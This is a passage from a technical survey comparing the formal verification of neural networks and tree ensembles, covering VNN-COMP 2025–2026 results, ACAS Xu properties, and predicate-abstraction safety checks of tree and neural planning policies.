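The networks classify images, detect malware, guide aircraft on taxiways and predict power flows, among other tasks. The smallest have about 100 parameters, and the largest, an image classifier, has 138 million. One benchmark consists of networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, much like the trees in Kantchelian and colleagues' hardness proof. The benchmark's creator knows which formulas have a solution, so it can be used to catch verifiers' wrong answers.

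### The results of 2025 and 2026

The regular track had 2,699 problems in 2025 and 3,373 in 2026:

| Tool | Place, 2025 | Solved, 2025 | Wrong or invalid, 2025 | Place, 2026 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong or invalid, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 95% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 78% | 0 | 3 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 90% | 5 | 4 | 78% | 94 |
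| NNV | 5 | 41% | 0 | 5 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 69% | 2 | 6 | 53% | 1 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 7 | 61% | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 8 | 50% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 9 | 46% | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 10 | 46% | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 59% | 0 | 11 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 53% | 55 | 12 | 17% | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 13 | 8% | 955 |

α,β-CROWN won both years. Its share of solved problems fell slightly because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. On the 16 that appeared in both years, it solved 95% of the problems in 2025 and 97% in 2026. On the eight additions, seven of which had been in the less popular extended track, it solved 83%. Marabou is not among the ranked tools in either year.

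The overall percentages depend heavily on one benchmark. Almost a third of the 2026 problems concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of them. A new benchmark of image classifiers trained to be robust was much harder. Its proposer had run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and it timed out on 2,994. The proposer deliberately included 18 of those 2,994 among the benchmark's 60 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 with an average limit of six minutes.

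SuperSimple is a baseline that first searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982, so splitting seems to matter mostly for proofs. The gap in proofs probably overstates the benefit of splitting, because several benchmarks leave out properties that simple linear bounds can prove. For the malware detectors, SuperSimple found 120 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 121.

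Vibecheck came second in its first year and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines many existing techniques, including zonotopes, MILP and linear bounds with splitting.

### Wrong answers and rounding

The last column for each year counts false answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so a high number does not necessarily mean that a tool's proofs are unsound. For example, Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late programming error. But SobolBox is unsound by design, because it samples inputs and declares a property true if it finds no violation near the highest and lowest outputs.

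In 2025, the organisers discovered that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two sets of results, one strict and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of violating the property. The table above uses the strict set, which determined the official ranking. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received credit for finding violations of all 50 properties, CORA for 18 proofs and NeuralSAT for 12. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers rose by the same amounts, 18 for CORA and 12 for NeuralSAT.

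The effect on NNV was larger. Under the strict rule, it scored highest on a set of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, with 190 proofs for 200 problems. With the tolerance, 19 of these proofs counted as wrong, and its score there dropped to zero. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain the unusually high number of proofs.

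In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs of a counterexample. A counterexample whose output comes within 0.0001 of a violation still earns the tool points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. NeuralSAT's penalised answers rose from 5 to 94, although both reports list the same version of its code. The stricter check is a likely reason.

In the competition's scoring, one wrong answer can outweigh several correct ones. On the 2026 benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 problems and got the other one wrong. Vibecheck scored higher by solving 53 with no wrong answers.

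A tool can also avoid the penalty for a wrong proof, because the organisers reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but this benchmark is a weak test of soundness because its creators had removed most problems for which an attack could find a counterexample.

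### Other changes, and the absence of trees

In 2026 the competition also adopted a new property language that can express properties of several networks or several uses of the same network. Tools need this to compare two unknown inputs, as in sensitivity and monotonicity checks.

Comparing the two rounds gives only a rough measure of progress. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, α,β-CROWN's count of solved problems rose from 129 to 160 out of 200. But NeuralSAT's rose from 112 to 137 with what appears to be unchanged code, so the 2026 problems were probably easier.

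None of the benchmarks described in either report contains a tree ensemble. Ladner and colleagues do not describe four new benchmarks in the extended track, but they list the models in these as networks too.

The benchmark most similar to trees consists of traffic-sign classifiers that use a step function, which jumps between −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. No tool proved any of its 45 properties in either year, but at most two could have been proved, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to the other 43 in 2025. The lack of proofs therefore does not show that the verifiers cannot handle step functions.

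## Trees and neural networks verified on the same tasks

Few studies have verified trees and neural networks on the same tasks. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noted that no established benchmark compared different kinds of model on both accuracy and safety requirements. The closest comparisons come from researchers who trained trees to imitate existing networks and then checked the trees against the same requirements as the networks.

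### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the system on which Elboher and colleagues tested neuron merging, advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. Its five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can stay on course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early prototype used a very large table with a score for each advisory in each situation, and gave the advisory with the lowest score. To compress the table, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained 45 neural networks, each for a different part of the input space.

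In 2017, Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks and checked them with Reluplex. For example, a network should always report "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never if it is close and on a collision course. Under Property 8, if the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved several of the properties and robustness around certain inputs, but the networks violate some of the other properties.

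In Elboher and colleagues' tests on these networks, Marabou on its own had not answered most queries about two properties after 20 hours, but CORA later verified one full network within seconds.

### Boosted trees for the same system

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted ensembles for the same task in 2021. The original table was not public, so they used the 45 networks to generate training data:

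1. They drew two million random inputs from each network's part of the input space and recorded the network's advisories.
2. They replaced every sample that violated one of the ten properties.
3. They trained an ensemble of 200 trees of depth 10 on half of the samples and tested it on the other half. All the ensembles were more than 95% accurate.

VoTE then checked the ensembles on a single processor core:

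| Property | Ensembles that passed | Ensembles that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 |
| 5, 8 and 10 | 1 each | 0 |
| 6, 7 and 9 | 0 | 1 each |

Most properties took about a second per ensemble. Property 7 took half a minute and property 8 took 634 seconds. VoTE never used more than about 210 MB of memory.

These times are short for such large ensembles, given that VoTE timed out on some digit images with much smaller forests. ACAS Xu models have only five inputs, which probably explains much of the difference. The ensembles came from CatBoost, whose trees use the same comparison at every node of a level, so 200 trees of depth 10 have at most 2,000 different comparisons. These comparisons divide the five-dimensional input space into at most about 10^13 cells, far fewer than the 2^2000 ways to pick one leaf from each tree.

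The seven failures show that an ensemble can violate a property even when none of its training samples do. The violations occurred on inputs between the samples.

The study doesn't show how much easier trees are to verify than networks. An ensemble and the network it imitates are different functions, and the network's known faults were deliberately removed from the ensemble's training data. A property can therefore hold for one model and fail for the other, which also affects verification time because a counterexample can end the search early. The studies also used different computers, several years apart.

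The models also differ greatly in size. A network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has about 13,000 weights. An ensemble of 200 trees of depth 10 can have 204,800 leaves, each with five scores, or about a million numbers in total. Using trees instead of networks therefore speeds up verification but loses much of the compression that was the reason for using networks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani presented the experiment as a demonstration that VoTE can check varied requirements, and described the ten properties as sanity checks that fall short of a full safety argument.

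### Policies and predicate abstraction

The ACAS Xu properties concern one advisory at a time. In planning and robotics, a policy is a function that chooses an action in every state. Each action leads to a new state, so a choice that looks harmless can lead to an accident many steps later. A policy is safe if no run from an allowed starting state reaches an unsafe state before reaching the goal.

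There are usually too many states to check each one. Predicate abstraction groups states by whether they satisfy certain conditions, called predicates. These groups are the abstract states in the counterexample-guided loop that Clarke and colleagues developed for computer chips. In 2022, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann adapted predicate abstraction to neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their abstraction includes a step from one group to another only if the policy would move from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second.

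Suppose a truck moves along a line one position at a time, starting at 0, and must never reach position 9. Its policy drives right at positions below 6, left at 6 and 7, and right again at 8. The single predicate "the position is at least 9" divides the positions into a safe group and an unsafe one. The truck can step from the safe group to the unsafe one, because the policy drives right at 8. This counterexample is spurious, since the truck turns back at 6 and never gets to 8. Adding the predicate "the position is at least 7" separates positions 7 and 8 from the lower ones. The truck never leaves the group below 7, which proves that the policy is safe. However, the policy is useless, because the truck moves back and forth between 5 and 6 forever. Studies therefore report how often a policy reaches its goal as well as whether it is safe.

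In 2023, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the refinement in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. The solver, Marabou, only has to analyze the network for one step between two groups at a time, rather than for a whole run.

### From Marabou to Veritas

In 2024, Jain and colleagues used the same method for tree ensembles. The abstraction doesn't depend on the kind of model, so they only had to replace Marabou with Veritas, a solver for trees. Veritas searches for an input on which a given class, here an action, gets the highest score.

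The difficulty was that this version of Veritas accepts only limits on single variables, whereas planning problems have conditions such as y − x = 3. The rules for how an action changes the state also link each variable's old value to its new one. Jain and colleagues expressed such conditions as additional trees:

1. They add the variables of the next state as extra inputs.
2. For a condition on whole-number variables, they list all the combinations of values that violate it. For y − x = 3, one of these is x = 1 and y = 3.
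3. For each combination, they add a tree that outputs zero everywhere except on that combination. There, it lowers the score of the action in question by the difference between the highest and lowest totals that any action could have.

After this penalty, the action cannot outscore any other, so Veritas finds only inputs that satisfy the condition. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but most conditions in these problems involve only a few. Real-valued variables have infinitely many values, so for these the method penalises boxes between the ensemble's thresholds in which the condition cannot hold.

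The experiments covered four kinds of task. In Blocksworld a policy rearranges blocks, and in Transport it drives a truck that delivers packages. Beluga is a simplified Airbus logistics problem in which aircraft parts may arrive in the wrong order, and the policy must never fill all the storage racks. Turtlebot is a small robot that must not drive into a wall. Jain and colleagues trained forests and boosted ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to imitate neural policies. They kept the best performers for each task and chose the smaller ensembles when performance was tied.

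The tree policies usually chose the same action as their neural teachers and reached the goal about as often, although Beluga was sometimes harder to learn. With one exception, the tree policies were faster to verify than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases, the verifier proved a tree policy safe, sometimes within seconds, but did not finish verifying its neural teacher within the 12-hour limit. Veritas was at least ten times as fast as Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest Blocksworld tasks, where Gurobi was competitive.

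A proof about trees trained to imitate a neural policy doesn't carry over to the policy itself, as one Turtlebot result shows. The neural policy could drive the robot into a wall, but the trees were safe because they rotated the robot at the last step. According to Jain and colleagues, this was a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the trees for behaving differently.

### Faster verification and repair since 2024

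*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) compares predicate abstraction with another method on the 30 tree policies for tasks with whole-number variables. Predicate abstraction settled 26 of them within 12 hours and 4 GB, 21 of these in less than 30 seconds.

Their own method stores whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams. These resemble the diagrams in XCount but end only in "yes" or "no". Starting from the set of allowed starting states, the method works out where the policy would choose each action and computes all the states that could follow. It continues until it finds an unsafe state or no new ones. The fastest version analyses the policy only on the states it has just reached. Some of the times were:

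| Task | Trees × depth | Predicate abstraction | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six blocks, boosted | 20 × 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| Six blocks, forest | 10 × 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
| Eight blocks, boosted | 30 × 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| Eight blocks, forest | 30 × 15 | unfinished | unfinished |
| Transport, boosted | 10 × 4 | 1,075 s | 2 s |
| Beluga, forest | 20 × 6 | 26 s | 4 s |

The Transport policy in the table is unsafe, and the five other rows concern safe ones.

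Another version analyses the policy on the whole state space in advance, with a procedure much like VoTE's, stopping early if a bound leaves only one possible action. On a Transport forest with 20 trees of depth 15, the analysis took 8,419 seconds without early stopping, 4,919 with interval bounds, and 3,472 with bounds on the differences between actions' scores within each leaf.

These experiments also give some evidence on the order in which to process the trees, a question VoTE's developers had left open. The times above are for alternating between the trees. With depth-first order, the version with interval bounds took 7,659 seconds. On the forest for six blocks, alternating cut the time from 1,319 to 657 seconds.

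*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, presents a way to repair unsafe policies. The method runs the policy many times to find unsafe runs and the decisions that caused them. A MILP solver then changes the leaf values as little as possible so that the policy chooses differently in those states. Trees suit this repair because each state reaches only one leaf per tree, whereas almost any weight in a neural network may affect a given decision.

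The results table lists 21 cases, mostly with ensembles of 20 trees of depth 5. After repair, six policies were provably safe. In 12 other cases the policy became safer, but the verifier ran out of time or memory before it could determine whether the policy was completely safe. Before repair, one Beluga policy was unsafe from every starting state and reached the goal in 69% of runs. After repair, it was provably safe and always reached the goal. In a Blocksworld task, however, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the repaired policy tended to loop.

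### A single tree copied from a network

The idea of verifying a tree in place of a network is older than these studies. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained single decision trees to imitate neural policies. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy, which at first is the network itself, and record the states it visits.
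2. Label each state with the action that the network would choose there.
3. Sample the states so that those where a wrong action would cost the most appear more often.
4. Train a tree on this sample and use it as the next policy.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree. The weighting in step 3 produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as large as those from an earlier method.

The researchers tested trees on two versions of the video game Pong. For the Atari version, they verified only robustness, because they had no equations for how the game works. The tree received object positions instead of screen pixels. For a toy version, in which a wall replaces the opponent, they wanted to prove that the tree never loses. They wrote the tree and the ball's movement as one formula and used an SMT solver to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and moves down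 always bounces back up within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies to every later bounce, so the tree never loses.

The solver found a counterexample to the claim that the tree never loses. Bastani and colleagues eliminated it by making the paddle slightly longer, so their proof holds for an easier game than the original. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later cited this work as evidence that trees are easier to verify than networks, noting that the checks took only seconds. But they doubted that single trees would be good enough for harder problems, which was one of their reasons for working on ensembles.

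Bastani and colleagues also verified a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, November 2026) extended this to an average of at least 92.7 steps. Its verifier starts with a box of possible states, cuts it along the tree's leaf boxes and computes where each piece can move next. When it finds a possible failure, training continues from the states that led to it. Before this retraining, the average was 63.8 steps.

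None of the policies that almost always succeeded in ordinary runs was provably safe for the target of 200 steps, and one was provably safe for only 27. In a second task, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 retraining attempts on this task, the resulting tree provably reaches the goal from every starting position.

In the pole task, the verifier's approximation is loose because of the physics, not the tree. The states that can follow a box of states generally don't form a box, so the verifier uses a larger box that contains them. The excess builds up over the steps, so a reported failure may be a false alarm.

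### How far the advantage of trees extends

The robustness of a single tree is quick to check, but some other questions about trees are harder. In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that no algorithm can always decide whether a system controlled by a decision tree is safe, even if the system follows the simplest laws of motion. Over a limited time, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

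Like trees, some neural networks have a structure that helps verifiers. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested networks whose hidden neurons compute "and" or "or" of true/false conditions. With a 24-hour limit, predicate abstraction settled only 5 of 26 tasks for ordinary neural policies. For the formula networks, it settled 12 or 16, depending on how they were trained. Most of these formula-network results showed that the policy was unsafe. Four of the 16 results were proofs of safety, but the training method used for those 16 also produced some policies that reached the goal far less often than the original networks. In one case, proving a formula network safe took 43 seconds, while checking the ordinary network took 22,528.

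Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended the method for ordinary networks in 2026 to systems in which the outcomes of actions have known probabilities (*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*).

In all these comparisons, the trees lost little or no accuracy, but the inputs were few and already meaningful, such as positions, speeds or numbers of packages. Such inputs are close to the tabular data on which trees already do well. Jain and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux on why tree models still outperformed deep learning on typical tabular data. They suggest that where full verification is realistic, trees often offer a better balance between quality and ease of verification, but they call this a hypothesis that needs much more work.

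It is doubtful that trees are easier to verify than neural networks on images. In the digit experiments, CORA settled all the sampled images on three networks, while VoTE left some undecided for a forest, even though its test allowed smaller changes to each pixel. The two tests used different samples and time limits, so they don't show that networks are easier to verify on digits, but they are evidence against a general rule that trees are easier.
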